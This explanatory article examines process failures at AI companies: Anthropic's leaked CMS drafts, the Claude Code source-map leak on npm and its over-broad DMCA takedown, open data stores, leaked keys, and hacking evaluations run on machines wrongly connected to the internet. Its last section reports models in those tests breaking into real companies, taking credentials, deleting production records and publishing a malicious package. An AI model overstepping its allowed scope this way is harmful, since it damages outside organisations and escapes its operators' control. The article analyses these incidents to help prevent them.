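# Human process failures behind security incidents at AI companies

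## What counts as a process failure in an AI company

A process failure is a fault in the way people do, check or organise routine work. In a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI), such a fault can put private code on a public download site, leave draft documents open to anyone who requests them, or connect a test machine to the internet when its owners think it is isolated. The company's own staff and tools cause these incidents, usually during ordinary work, so they can happen without an intruder.

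The subject drew attention in spring 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, exposed internal material twice within a week. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, reported that anyone with some technical knowledge could fetch close to 3,000 unpublished files from the company's content management system (CMS), the software that stores and displays its website's content. A spokesperson blamed "human error in the CMS configuration". Five days later, Anthropic accidentally included the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in an update. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, quoted the company as calling this "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach".

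Attributing the leak to "human error" rules out an intruder but explains very little else. People wrote the settings and the packaging rules and decided how many checks to have, so almost any accident in such a system involves human error somewhere. Explaining why the files got out still requires finding out what someone did just beforehand and which check, if there was one, should have caught it.

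### What there is to protect

An AI company has five main things to protect, and they get out by different routes.

| What the company holds | What it is | How it can get out |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers a model learned in training; whoever has them can run the model | An intruder or insider copies them; staff store them with the wrong permissions |
| Source code | The readable instructions behind products and internal tools | A release includes internal files; staff paste code into an outside service |
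| Customer data | Conversations, uploaded files, account details | A thief uses stolen passwords; staff leave a database open or send a file to the wrong person |
| Unreleased plans | Draft announcements, product names, event details | Drafts sit on a public server before publication |
| Test environments | Machines on which staff try out models, sometimes on hacking tasks | Someone leaves a network connection open, and the program under test gets out or a stranger gets in |

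For test environments the usual safeguard is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should keep a program from reaching anything outside it.

The weights stayed private in March 2026, but the leaked code still mattered because some of Claude Code's ability comes from its "harness", the software around the model that instructs it how to use other tools and limits its behaviour. As Nolan points out, a competitor could study the harness to improve its own product. Code also leaks frequently in smaller quantities. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by the American telecoms company, found that source code was by far the most common type of data that employees sent to outside AI services against company policy.

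### When an exposure is a security incident

A security incident is an event in which code, data or systems become open to people or programs that should not have access, with or without an attacker. People disagree about whether an attacker is necessary. *Computer Security Incident*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, does not require one. It covers any "actual or potential jeopardy" to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information, as well as violations of security policy. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current guidance, uses a similar definition, but all seven of its example incidents involve an attacker. A company that plans its response around those examples could easily have no plan for accidentally publishing its own files.

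"Breach" also has more than one meaning. Verizon uses it for any incident with confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party, not just exposure. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that strangers had copied and dissected the Claude Code source within hours of its release, so by Verizon's definition this was a breach. Anthropic evidently used the word more narrowly, and meant that nobody had broken in. Both usages are common, so readers of company statements should check which one is meant.

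### The release pipeline

A release pipeline is the sequence of manual and automated steps that turns internal code into something the public can download or use. Companies arrange it differently. An ordinary one runs roughly like this:

1. **Write (manual).** A programmer changes the code. AI tools may do much of the typing, but someone still decides what to submit.
2. **Review (mostly manual).** A colleague reads the proposed change, which programmers call a pull request, and approves it or sends it back. Software can help: Anthropic lists pull-request monitoring among the safeguards in its risk report.
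3. **Build (automated).** A program converts the readable code into the form that computers will run. With closed-source products a tool called a bundler normally scrambles the source files at this point, as *Inside Claude Code* explains. The build can also produce a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code back to the readable original.
4. **Package (automated, following rules that someone wrote by hand).** A tool gathers the files for release into one bundle.
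5. **Publish (often a single manual command).** The bundle goes to a public registry, a site from which developers download and update software.
6. **Monitor (mixed).** Alarms and people watch for trouble, and somebody has to act on what they find.

In this sequence, review happens before the package is built, so the reviewer usually sees only the lines that changed. A careful review in step 2 therefore gives no assurance about a stray file in step 4. The automated steps also depend on decisions that people made earlier. If a programmer wrote the packaging rule two years ago and the build has since begun to produce a new kind of file, the tool will follow the old rule and ship the new file.

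Websites often have a much shorter pipeline. Nolan reports that the system Anthropic used made every uploaded file public unless someone set it to private, so uploading a draft published it by default.

### Active errors and latent conditions

The British psychologist James Reason developed the standard vocabulary for this difference between the recent act and the old decision. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) examines disasters including Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle and the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. The crew left the doors open by oversight, but they were overworked and short-staffed, and management was pressing them hard to keep to the docking schedule at Dover. The official inquiry concluded that the people on the spot had inherited the system's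 defects more than they had caused the disaster.

An active error is the slip or wrong decision that immediately precedes an incident. A latent condition is a weakness in design, staffing, defaults or procedure that was present before the active error and let it do harm. Reason calls the first an "active failure", and in 1990 he called the second a "latent failure". In *Human error* (Reason, 2000), he used "latent conditions" instead and stressed that the decisions behind them may be mistaken "but they need not be". For example, a default of "public" is sensible in software for publishing web pages, but it becomes a latent condition once people also keep secret drafts there.

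Reason supported this with data from nuclear plants. In 1985 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, analysed 180 reports of significant events and identified 387 root causes. It attributed 52% of them to human performance. Within that group, 43% were deficient procedures or documentation and 16% were failures to follow procedures. Reason concluded that operators had initiated only about 8% of all the root causes. Since 16% of 52% is about 8%, he seems to have counted only the failures to follow procedures. This favours his argument, because a worker who does the wrong thing for lack of training has also made an active error. But adding the whole category for lack of knowledge or training (18% of the group) brings the total to only about 18%, so his conclusion still holds, at least for nuclear plants in the early 1980s. Nobody has published a comparable count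 for AI companies.

Reason uses the Swiss cheese model to explain how the two combine. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese with holes that open, close and move. Harm gets through only when the holes in all the slices line up.

Suppose someone puts a pan of oil on the stove, goes to answer the phone, and forgets the pan. Forgetting it is the active error. This usually does no harm, because someone else walks into the kitchen, the stove cuts out by itself, or the smoke alarm sounds. But this time the rest of the family is out, the landlord bought a cheaper stove without a cut-off, and someone removed the alarm's battery in spring because toast kept setting it off, so the oil catches fire. The problems with the stove and the alarm had existed for months without causing damage, and both would remain for the next tenant if a fire investigator recorded only the forgotten pan as the cause.

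Engineers call the use of several safeguards in series defence in depth. If three checks each miss one bad release in ten and fail independently, together they miss one in a thousand. If all three rely on the same wrong configuration file, they miss one in ten. A single fault that defeats several safeguards at once is called a common-cause failure. The Swiss cheese diagram makes such failures easy to overlook because it shows the safeguards as separate slices.

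The Swiss cheese model's popularity doesn't prove that it works. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* quotes the safety expert Ronald Westrum, who remembered a conference where six speakers in a row showed the same diagram. Reason himself conceded in 1990 that his terms were "unacceptably vague", and he set a test for the idea: investigators must be able to find latent conditions before an accident. If they can find them only afterwards, when hindsight bias makes everything look obvious, the concept is of little use. Some latent conditions at AI companies seem to pass this test. For example, on any day before March 26, an auditor could have requested a list of files from Anthropic's web system without logging in.

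The model did change where investigators look. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* contrasts it with Heinrich's domino model from the 1930s, which describes an accident as a row of five falling dominoes, four of which concern the person who erred. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err is Human* (2000), on safety in American health care, argues against stopping at that person because blaming an individual leaves the contributing factors unchanged, so the same error is likely to happen again.

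### Slips, mistakes and violations

The type of active error determines which remedies can work. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, classifies these errors by intention. In a slip, the person means to do the right thing but does something else, such as pressing the wrong button. In a lapse, the person forgets a step. In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the intention was wrong. In a violation, the person deliberately breaks a rule.

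The types of human failure can be hard to tell apart. *Understanding human failure*, a training sheet for British builders, gives forgetting to switch on the kettle when making tea as an example of a slip, although by HSE's own definition it is a lapse. Slips and lapses have the same causes (familiar tasks, interruptions) and the same remedies, so "slip" is used here for both.

In a release pipeline, the same leak could come about in any of these ways:

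- An engineer who has published a hundred updates runs the command from the wrong folder. That is a slip. HSE warns that training cannot eliminate slips, because the person already knows how to do the task; a better-designed tool can make them rarer or harmless.
- An engineer believes that the packaging tool leaves out debugging files by default, and it doesn't. That is a mistake, and here training and good documentation do help.
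- An engineer skips the final inspection because the release is late. That is a violation.

HSE describes violations as usually well-meaning, committed by people trying to get the job done with bad equipment or unworkable rules. Verizon's figures are consistent with this. Convenience was a motive in 60% of the breaches in which insiders misused their access, and money in 33%. In the typical convenience case, an employee emails company data to a personal account to work from home. In what Reason calls a just culture, an organization has to decide which violations deserve punishment, and knowing that somebody broke a rule is not enough to decide.

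Outsiders often can't tell which kind of error occurred. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Nolan that the Claude Code leak looked as if someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, which would make it a violation. Anthropic replied that nobody had bypassed them. If so, the fault lies more with the process than with the employee, because the safeguards already had a gap that let half a million lines of source code out.

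### Attacks and misbehaving models

Process failures need to be separated from outside attacks and model misbehaviour. In an outside attack, someone without permission forces or tricks their way in. In model misbehaviour, an AI system does something its operators didn't ask for or had forbidden.

Attacks are far more common than errors in the general statistics. Verizon collected more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from the year to October 2025 and attributed 1,750 of them (about 8%) to employee error. Most of these errors were misdelivery (sending data to the wrong recipient), misconfiguration or loss. Errors had made up 12% of breaches in the previous edition and 25% in the one before that. Verizon found that errors caused slightly more breaches than a year earlier but the total grew faster, so the fall in their share probably isn't a sign of progress. The count also includes only exposures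 that were noticed and reported. Security researchers find most of the open data stores, and Verizon admits that it doesn't know how often someone else had already copied the data.

Real cases rarely fit into one category. A breach through a software flaw that the company has known about for weeks, for example, is both a crime and a maintenance problem. Exploiting software flaws is now the most common way for attackers to get in, accounting for 31% of breaches. Yet organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the critical flaws on the US government's list of those that attackers already exploit, and the median repair took 43 days.

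Besides process failures and security incidents, AI companies face risks from how their models behave. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers an Anthropic risk report that includes examples of all three. The missing filters look like a process failure. The report also describes a security incident that the company contained within 90 minutes of learning of it, without losing model weights or customer data. Finally, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

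The categories are hardest to separate in those tests. Suppose a model in a hacking exercise reaches a real company's computers. The model went somewhere it shouldn't have, but someone had also left the test machine with an open connection to the outside. Closing the connection protects that company from that test, but the model will behave the same way in the next sandbox that has a gap. Retraining the model leaves the connection open, so a later model could use it.

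## How internal code and files were published by mistake

Companies publish internal material by accident in two main ways. A release can include material the company did not mean to send, as in Anthropic's Claude Code leak of 31 March 2026. Files can also be left in publicly readable storage, as in the leak of Anthropic's draft web pages five days earlier.

### From source code to public package

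The readable source of Claude Code is nearly 2,000 files written in TypeScript, a programming language. Before a release, a bundler combines files like these into one or a few JavaScript files that a computer can run. Bun, the bundler that Anthropic uses and now owns, can also "minify" the result by removing spaces and replacing descriptive names with very short ones. A function called `countUnreadMessages` might become `a`. The program works as before, but the comments, most of the names and the division into files are gone.

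Minified code is also hard for the company's own engineers to debug. When the program crashes on a customer's computer, the error report might place the fault at line 1, column 48,210, which doesn't show where it is in the original code. A source map matches each position in the minified file with a file and line in the original, so an engineer who loads the map can go straight to the faulty line.

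That table of positions reveals little by itself, but the format also has an optional field, `sourcesContent`, which can hold the complete text of every original file. *VibeGuard* (2026), a paper that proposes an automatic checker for software packages, treats a map with only positions as a minor leak and a map with that field filled in as complete disclosure of the source. Both kinds of file end in `.map`, so the file name doesn't show whether the source text is included.

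Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. To publish there, a person or script runs a command in the project's folder. The npm tool then compresses the files into a single archive and uploads it under a new version number. Nobody at the registry checks whether the publisher meant to include each file. Once the archive is uploaded, anyone can download and open it, and the publisher cannot recall those copies.

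npm packs nearly everything in the folder unless the publisher narrows the selection. The publisher can list what to leave out in a file called `.npmignore`, or list what to include in the `files` field of the project's settings.

### The Claude Code release

Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with a source map in the package. Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain start-up, noticed the map and announced it on X on 31 March. The Hacker News reported that his post received more than 28.8 million views within a few days. The map led to about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of code. Anthropic withdrew the version, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that the public version numbers now skip from 2.1.87 to 2.1.89.

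Reports differ on where the code itself was. Axios reported that the source map pointed to a zip archive in Anthropic's cloud storage. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* agrees and adds that anyone could download the archive. The security company Trend Micro instead described the code as part of the package, delivered to everyone who installed it. PiunikaWeb likewise wrote that people could rebuild the full source from the map.

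The size of the map supports the second version. PiunikaWeb put it at roughly 60 megabytes. Spread over 512,000 lines, that is almost 120 characters per line, and lines of code are usually much shorter. The file was therefore large enough to hold all of Anthropic's source and a good deal of other people's code. A map that held only positions and a web address would probably have been far smaller. The archive may well have existed too, since both accounts could be true.

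If the map only gave the code's address, the leak required two mistakes, including the map in the package and leaving the storage area publicly accessible. Anthropic could then have stopped further downloads by closing the storage. If the map contained the code itself, including it in the package was enough to cause the leak, and every copy of version 2.1.88 contained the source code.

It is also unclear why the build produced a source map. Trend Micro and InfoQ wrote that Bun generates source maps by default, but Bun's documentation listed the default as "none" in November 2026. The default could have changed after March, but neither report cites evidence for its claim. NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source*, a blog post from a software vendor, attributes the map to a known bug that made Bun produce maps even when developers had turned them off. That explanation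 looks weak because the fix that Bun (2026) prepared changes the part of the software that serves web pages to browsers, and Claude Code is a command-line tool that people install from a package.

Most likely, someone had turned on source maps because engineers need them to read crash reports. *VibeGuard* calls the map "a legitimate build output", and if that is right, nothing failed until the packaging stage. This would also explain why code review didn't help, since review comes before the build.

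Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, gave the closest thing to an official explanation. He wrote that Anthropic's release process had a few manual steps and that "we didn't do one of the steps correctly". He didn't identify the step. ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated* takes its title from another of his posts, in which he blamed the process rather than any individual.

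Trend Micro identified a gap in the project's exclusion list, which did not cover `.map` files. This is compatible with Cherny's account. The list may never have mentioned these files, and the person making each release may have been expected to delete them by hand. In that case, the incomplete list would be the latent condition and the forgotten deletion would be the active error. The missed step could equally have been choosing the right build settings or checking the finished package, and the public statements don't establish which it was.

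### Did someone bypass the safeguards?

Roy Paz, the LayerX researcher who suspected that someone had taken a shortcut around Anthropic's release safeguards, also told Nolan that large companies usually put code through several checks, "like a vault requiring several keys to open", and that Anthropic didn't seem to have such a process.

The two accusations are hard to reconcile, because an employee can't bypass checks that don't exist. Anthropic's reply that nobody had bypassed the normal safeguards addresses only the first. Cherny's explanation supports that reply, since doing a step wrongly isn't the same as skipping the process. But it also partly supports Paz's other criticism, because one badly performed step put the entire source on a public registry. Either no later check existed or the later checks didn't look for this, which is weak protection for a product with this much commercial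 value.

The harm to Anthropic is harder to assess. Axios reported that the code contained dozens of switches for features that Anthropic had built but not released, which showed competitors what it was planning. The code also mentioned Capybara, a name from the draft announcement that had leaked the week before, so each leak made the other more credible. InfoQ quoted a sceptic who pointed out that the minified program had always been public, and that a determined person could already extract its instructions to the model. But the original names, comments and file structure save anyone studying the code a lot of work.

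The leak also harmed outsiders. The Hacker News reported that criminals lured curious developers with fake copies of the leaked code, which installed data-stealing software when run.

### Exclusion lists and allow-lists

If someone forgets to list a file, it gets published under an exclusion list, which "fails open", but stays private under an allow-list, which "fails closed".

| What happens | Under an exclusion list | Under an allow-list |
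|---|---|---|
| The build begins to produce a new kind of file | The file ships, and probably nobody notices | The file stays behind |
| Programmers add a file that the product needs | The file ships, as intended | The file stays behind, the product breaks, and someone corrects the list |
| Someone enters a whole folder in the list | Everything in the folder stays behind | Everything in the folder ships, including files added later |
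| Someone deletes the list | npm packs nearly everything | npm packs nearly everything |
| The bundler writes the map into the program file itself | The map ships | The map ships |

Allow-lists annoy people because a mistake in one makes a test fail or users complain within the hour, as the second row shows. That quick feedback is also a large part of why they work. A mistake in an exclusion list doesn't affect how the product runs, so the owner may learn of it from a stranger's post on X.

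Whoever writes an exclusion list also has to predict every file that any tool might produce in future, while writing an allow-list only requires knowing what the product needs today. For a command-line tool, this might be a handful of files, most of which rarely change.

The last three rows show that an allow-list does not always prevent a leak. An allow-list that names a folder called `dist`, where many projects put the whole output of the build, would have let the Claude Code map through, just as an incomplete exclusion list would. Deleting either list returns npm to its permissive default, so *VibeGuard* reports a critical problem when a project has neither. Bun can also append a map to the end of the program file, where a rule that checks only file names can miss it. Somebody, or some tool, therefore has to inspect the contents of the finished package. npm has a command that lists the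 files it would include, without publishing them, and InfoQ recommends running it before each release. The list would show a stray 60-megabyte file, but not a map inside another file.

*VibeGuard* gives a reason to expect more of these mistakes as AI writes more code. It argues that coding models tend to add things, such as a build step or a new component, and rarely confirm that something is absent. The paper offers this as a rationale for its design, and it would be equally true of many human programmers, whose task descriptions also list what to add. Still, someone who asks an AI tool to set up a release may never have heard of `.npmignore`, which would make it hard for them to notice that the file is incomplete.

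### The earlier exposure

In February 2025, an early version of Claude Code had already exposed its original code in a similar way. According to Nolan, that code showed how the tool worked and how it connected to Anthropic's internal systems, and Anthropic removed the software and took the public code down.

Reports differ on how many times this has happened. Axios called the 2026 leak the second in just over a year. InfoQ called it "reportedly the third instance of this class of error" and mentioned that several versions in 2025 had included full source maps. The difference may depend on whether one counts faulty packages or episodes. Either way, Anthropic had more than a year's notice that source maps could end up in this package. A check for `.map` files takes a few lines of code, but any changes the company made after the first leak did not include a check that could stop the one in March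 2026.

### The takedown that went too far

After the code was published, Anthropic tried to remove the copies, and this also went wrong. Most of the copies were on GitHub, a site where many programmers store and share code in projects called repositories. A user can make a personal copy of someone else's repository, called a fork, and GitHub tracks which original each fork came from. A group of related copies is called a network.

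Anthropic sent GitHub a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law under which websites remove material when a copyright owner complains. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*, the notice targeted one repository containing the leaked code, along with nearly 100 forks. But GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories.

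GitHub's usual policy should prevent this. In *A Better DMCA Process*, an older post announcing the policy, GitHub noted that forks can differ a great deal from the original and said it would require copyright owners to investigate and name each one. But GitHub makes an exception for large networks of forks. According to PiunikaWeb, this network had more than 100 repositories, and Anthropic had claimed that most of the forks infringed to the same extent as the parent. GitHub disabled all of them on that basis.

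Many of the 8,100 repositories contained no leaked code. They were forks of a repository that Anthropic itself had published for people to use, with examples and documentation. They could easily have been included if the leaked copy had started as a fork of that public repository, because GitHub would then have grouped all the copies together. One developer lost a fork in which he had only edited a skill, a set of instructions for the tool. The technology writer Gergely Orosz called the action an abuse of the law. Cherny replied that it was unintentional, and a colleague, Thariq Shihipar, attributed it to "a communication mistake".

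Within hours, Anthropic narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks, according to an intellectual property blog post, *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026). The figure in the title is the number of repositories affected, not notices. The final request therefore covered a little over 1% of the repositories GitHub had disabled, and the others came back online.

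This had also happened before. On 10 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) complained to GitHub about a repository that held Claude Code material. The notice named well over a hundred forks and stated that all or most forks in the network infringed to the same extent. Because of this statement, GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 438 repositories. Anthropic filed another notice the same day, which covered 15 repositories. The first paragraph of the public record of the 2025 case described the effect of the statement about forks. Whoever prepared the 2026 notice either hadn't seen this record or didn't expect the network to include innocent people.

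Over-broad takedowns are common on GitHub. Jenkins cites GitHub's figures for 2025, when 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories, or about 18 each, but those totals don't show how many of the repositories deserved to be taken down. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* cites a *Wall Street Journal* figure of more than 8,000 removed "copies and adaptations" of the code. That total appears to come from the same sweep, so it would include the legitimate forks.

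The takedown didn't contain the leak either. In early April The Hacker News still found the code in a public repository with 82,000 forks. A Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, had used a rival company's AI tool to rewrite the core of the program in another programming language overnight, and the result, Claw-Code, stayed up. Whether it infringes Anthropic's copyright is untested. Jenkins also questions how much of the original code is protected by copyright, since Claude Code reportedly wrote around 90% of its own code and American law doesn't protect work created by a machine alone.

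### Storage that is public until someone closes it

Anthropic's drafts leaked because nobody marked them private in a storage service that let everyone read files by default. Such a default works like an exclusion list, since each confidential file is protected only if a person remembers to restrict it. Forgetting to do so causes no error.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, revealed on 26 March that a draft announcement of an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, was in a data store that anyone could search. Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge and another researcher, Paz, had found the material separately. Pauwels counted nearly 3,000 exposed files.

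That number makes the leak sound worse than it was. Many of the files were leftover images, banners and logos from old blog posts. Only a few appeared to be private, including the Mythos draft, a PDF about a retreat for chief executives and a file whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave. The high proportion of harmless files probably contributed to the leak, because people have little reason to think about a store's privacy settings when nearly everything in it is harmless and bound for the public website.

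Anthropic confirmed that "an issue with one of our external CMS tools" had made the drafts accessible, but it didn't publish a technical account. The most detailed one is an outside reconstruction, iter.ca's *How the Claude Mythos leak happened*, by a blogger who investigated in order to find out whether the leak was genuine. It runs as follows:

1. Anthropic kept the text of its website in Sanity, a content management system from another company. Anthropic's own server apparently fetched the text and fitted it into page designs, so visitors' browsers never had to contact Sanity.
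2. By default, Sanity lets anyone read a project's published content without logging in. This is useful for websites whose pages fetch their text directly. Anthropic's pages didn't, but nobody had turned the feature off.
3. On 13 March someone at Anthropic created the Mythos draft and, the blogger thinks, marked it as published within Sanity without building a web page to display it. Nothing appeared on the website.
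4. Someone who was watching the open service came across the text. News of it broke on 26 March.
5. Anthropic deleted the draft. But Sanity keeps old revisions, by default for a year on corporate accounts, and anyone who may read a document may also read its earlier versions. The blogger could still retrieve the deleted draft.
6. The blogger emailed Anthropic at ten that night and had a reply nine minutes later. By the next morning, Anthropic had switched off all reading without a login.

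The blogger tested the open service directly, by asking Claude to try the requests, and read the old revisions, but only guessed at how the draft came to be marked as published and who first spotted it. The reconstruction concerns the text of documents, whereas Nolan's sources mostly described images, PDFs and audio files with their own public addresses. The text and the files may have been exposed in different ways at the same time.

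If the guess about publication is right, the employee's error was easy to make. To anyone checking Anthropic's website, "published" meant that a page was visible, but in Sanity it meant that the text was ready for use and, with the default setting, that anyone could read it. An employee who looked at the site after saving the text would have seen nothing there and concluded that the draft was still private.

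The first repair failed because it deleted the draft without turning off public access. Nolan reported that evening that Anthropic had removed the public's ability to search the store and retrieve documents, but the revision history was evidently still open. Deleting the draft was the obvious response under pressure, with a journalist on the phone, and it would have been enough on an ordinary website. But a content management system keeps old versions so that a deletion doesn't destroy anything. Turning off public reading blocked access to the draft, its history and every other document at once, and it didn't affect Anthropic's website, which had never used the feature.

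### Other open stores

Leaks through open storage are common among AI companies, and some have exposed much more sensitive material than Anthropic's drafts. In October 2026, the security news site Cybernews found an unprotected storage area belonging to 302.ai, a service that provides access to many companies' models. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reported 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) gave the same total and also mentioned business documents. *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (Fadilpašić, 2026) gave a slightly higher total.

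Cybernews didn't confirm any malicious access, but only the owner's access records (if the owner kept any) could show who else had gotten into the data store.

The Chinese company DeepSeek had a similar exposure in January 2025, days after its chatbot became famous. Wiz, a cloud security company, found a DeepSeek database that required no password within minutes of examining the company's public-facing systems. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. It also accepted commands, so a stranger could have changed or deleted the data as well as read it. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz got in touch. The database recorded internal operations and, unlike Anthropic's content system, had no public purpose, so the exposure is harder to excuse as the misuse of a sensible default.

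Files can also be exposed a third way, when someone sets permissions but makes them too broad, as in an older case at Microsoft. In 2020 Microsoft's AI researchers posted a link on GitHub for downloading some image-recognition models. The link itself granted access to anyone who had it. The researchers meant to share one collection of files, but the link opened the entire storage account. Wiz, which found the link in June 2023, counted 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers and more than 30,000 internal messages. Visitors could also use it to overwrite files, so an attacker could have tampered with the models that other researchers were downloading. The link was originally due to expire in October 2021, but someone renewed it until 2051.

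An expiry date is a safeguard that works even when everybody has forgotten about the link. Here, it meant somebody had to look at the link again after about a year. But to renew it, they only had to decide whether people still needed the download, and didn't have to check what else the link opened.

Default settings still cause problems in newer products. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking*, blamed default options for exposing confidential data through SpaceX's programming tool in November 2026. In such a case, the supplier chose the setting that puts the customer's files at risk.

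### Secrets left in public code

A small leaked file can do more damage than a large one if it contains a key, a long string of characters that a program uses like a password to identify itself to other services. Programmers often paste these keys, also called secrets, into code during testing and forget to remove them. If the code later becomes public, anyone who finds the key can use it to log in. Anthropic said that the Claude Code leak exposed no credentials, which made it much less dangerous than it could have been, although competitors could still learn from the source code.

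In November 2025 Wiz published a survey of companies on *Forbes* magazine's list of 50 leading private AI businesses. It found that 65% had leaked verified secrets on GitHub. Some were keys that could have given access to private models or training data. The figure counts companies, so one that leaked a single forgotten test key counts the same as one that leaks constantly. Wiz didn't survey a comparison group, so the figure also can't show whether AI companies are worse than others.

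Wiz found many of the secrets in places ordinary scanners don't check, such as deleted forks, old versions of files and employees' personal accounts. GitHub preserves history for the same reason Sanity does, so a key that a programmer deletes from the current code remains in earlier versions for anybody who looks. The reliable remedy is to cancel the key and issue a new one, which makes every old copy useless.

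Customers can leak keys in much the same way. International Business Times' *Claude Shared Chats Surface in Search Results Containing API Keys* (2026) reported in July that search engines were listing conversations that people had shared by public link. The chats contained CVs, cryptocurrency wallet details and keys for software services. Many of those users presumably meant the link only for a colleague or a friend, but they had made the page public, so search engines could list it.

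## How test environments were left connected to the internet

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests that the companies believed were offline. All four companies had used the same contractor, Irregular, which builds and runs security tests for AI developers.

### Why companies have models practise hacking

Before releasing a model, its developer needs to know how much the model could help a criminal break into computers, because that determines which safeguards the product needs. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, which is also used to train human security experts. Testers invent a scenario, such as a fictional company with a small network, and hide a piece of secret information (the "flag") on one of the company's machines. The model starts on a different machine and has to break in and retrieve the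 flag. Testers usually don't prescribe a method, because finding one is part of the skill they want to measure. Each attempt is called an evaluation run.

Anthropic began these tests in February 2025 with a set of 40 challenges. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that outside partners provide an independent assessment and more varied scenarios than the company could build alone. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes running thousands of simulations or more before a model's release, typically within 48 to 72 hours.

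Released models usually come with classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests. Testers switch these off to measure what the model itself can do, since they learn little about its hacking ability if it refuses to hack. In Anthropic's tests, the models kept their safety training but ran without the classifiers and the usual monitoring for misuse. Anthropic acknowledged that this is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", and said that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened.

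### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026 after searching its records, and a fourth in September. The incidents involved seven runs, and the model actively worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each. Irregular had built all four test environments. In each environment, the model had internet access, although Anthropic had told it that it didn't.

| Model | Runs | Second problem | Consequences |
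|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | The model had no way to abort its task | It broke into outside systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | The fictional target had the same name as a real company's website | It took login details, reached several hundred rows of production data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | None confirmed | It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed |
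| Internal research model | 1 | The target machine shut down during the run | It scanned about 9,000 outside targets and broke into a company's systems |

Production data is the information a business uses in its daily operations. In July, Anthropic considered the Opus 4.7 case the most serious in its effects. In its September follow-up, Anthropic wrote that it believed all 15 machines belonged to security companies that deliberately install new packages to inspect them, which makes those installs less alarming. But one of the machines leaked its login details, and Mythos 5 used them to get into its owner's live database.

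### The connection nobody checked

Anthropic wrote the prompt telling the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but Irregular had built the machines that the prompt described. Neither organisation noticed that the description was wrong.

Anthropic blamed both a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a "misconfiguration" that neither company had known about. These could be different faults. If Irregular meant to disconnect the machines and someone chose the wrong setting, the error was inside Irregular. But if Irregular left the connection on because its realistic tests often need one, while Anthropic expected it to be off, each company may have done what it intended, and the fault would be in what they had agreed or failed to agree.

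There is some evidence for both explanations. Irregular wrote that internet access was "unintentionally made available", which suggests a wrong setting. But Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, cited an unnamed source who said that the tests were typically internet-enabled and that Irregular and the AI companies "weren't fully aligned" on procedures and safeguards. Neither company has published the setting or the written specification for the tests, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

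Someone could have found either fault by trying to reach an outside website from the test machines before the runs began. Anthropic said that careful validation of "all internet access paths" would have helped. Every path needed checking because the openings were in different places. In the Opus 4.7 runs, the model's own environment had direct internet access. In the research model's run, the open connection was on the target machines, so a tester who tried only the model's starting machine could have concluded that the environment was cut off from the internet.

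The open connection usually did no harm, which helps explain why the fault lasted. According to Irregular, incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The Opus 4.6 incident dates from January, so at least one environment was already open about six months before Anthropic stopped its hacking tests in July. But a low rate offers little protection to a company that runs so many tests. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one incident in 10,000 independent runs would be about 63%.

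The prompt's false statement that the model was offline made the open connection more dangerous, because it gave the model a reason to treat any website it found as part of the exercise. Hacking tests often include realistic details, so a convincing company website wasn't proof that the company existed. Anthropic later concluded that its models had also disregarded strong evidence that the systems were real, but it still believes the incidents wouldn't have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

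### What the models were allowed to attack

None of the four prompts specified which systems the model had permission to attack. According to Irregular, the instructions for one test included the target's name and internal addresses, but those details didn't indicate that all other systems were off limits.

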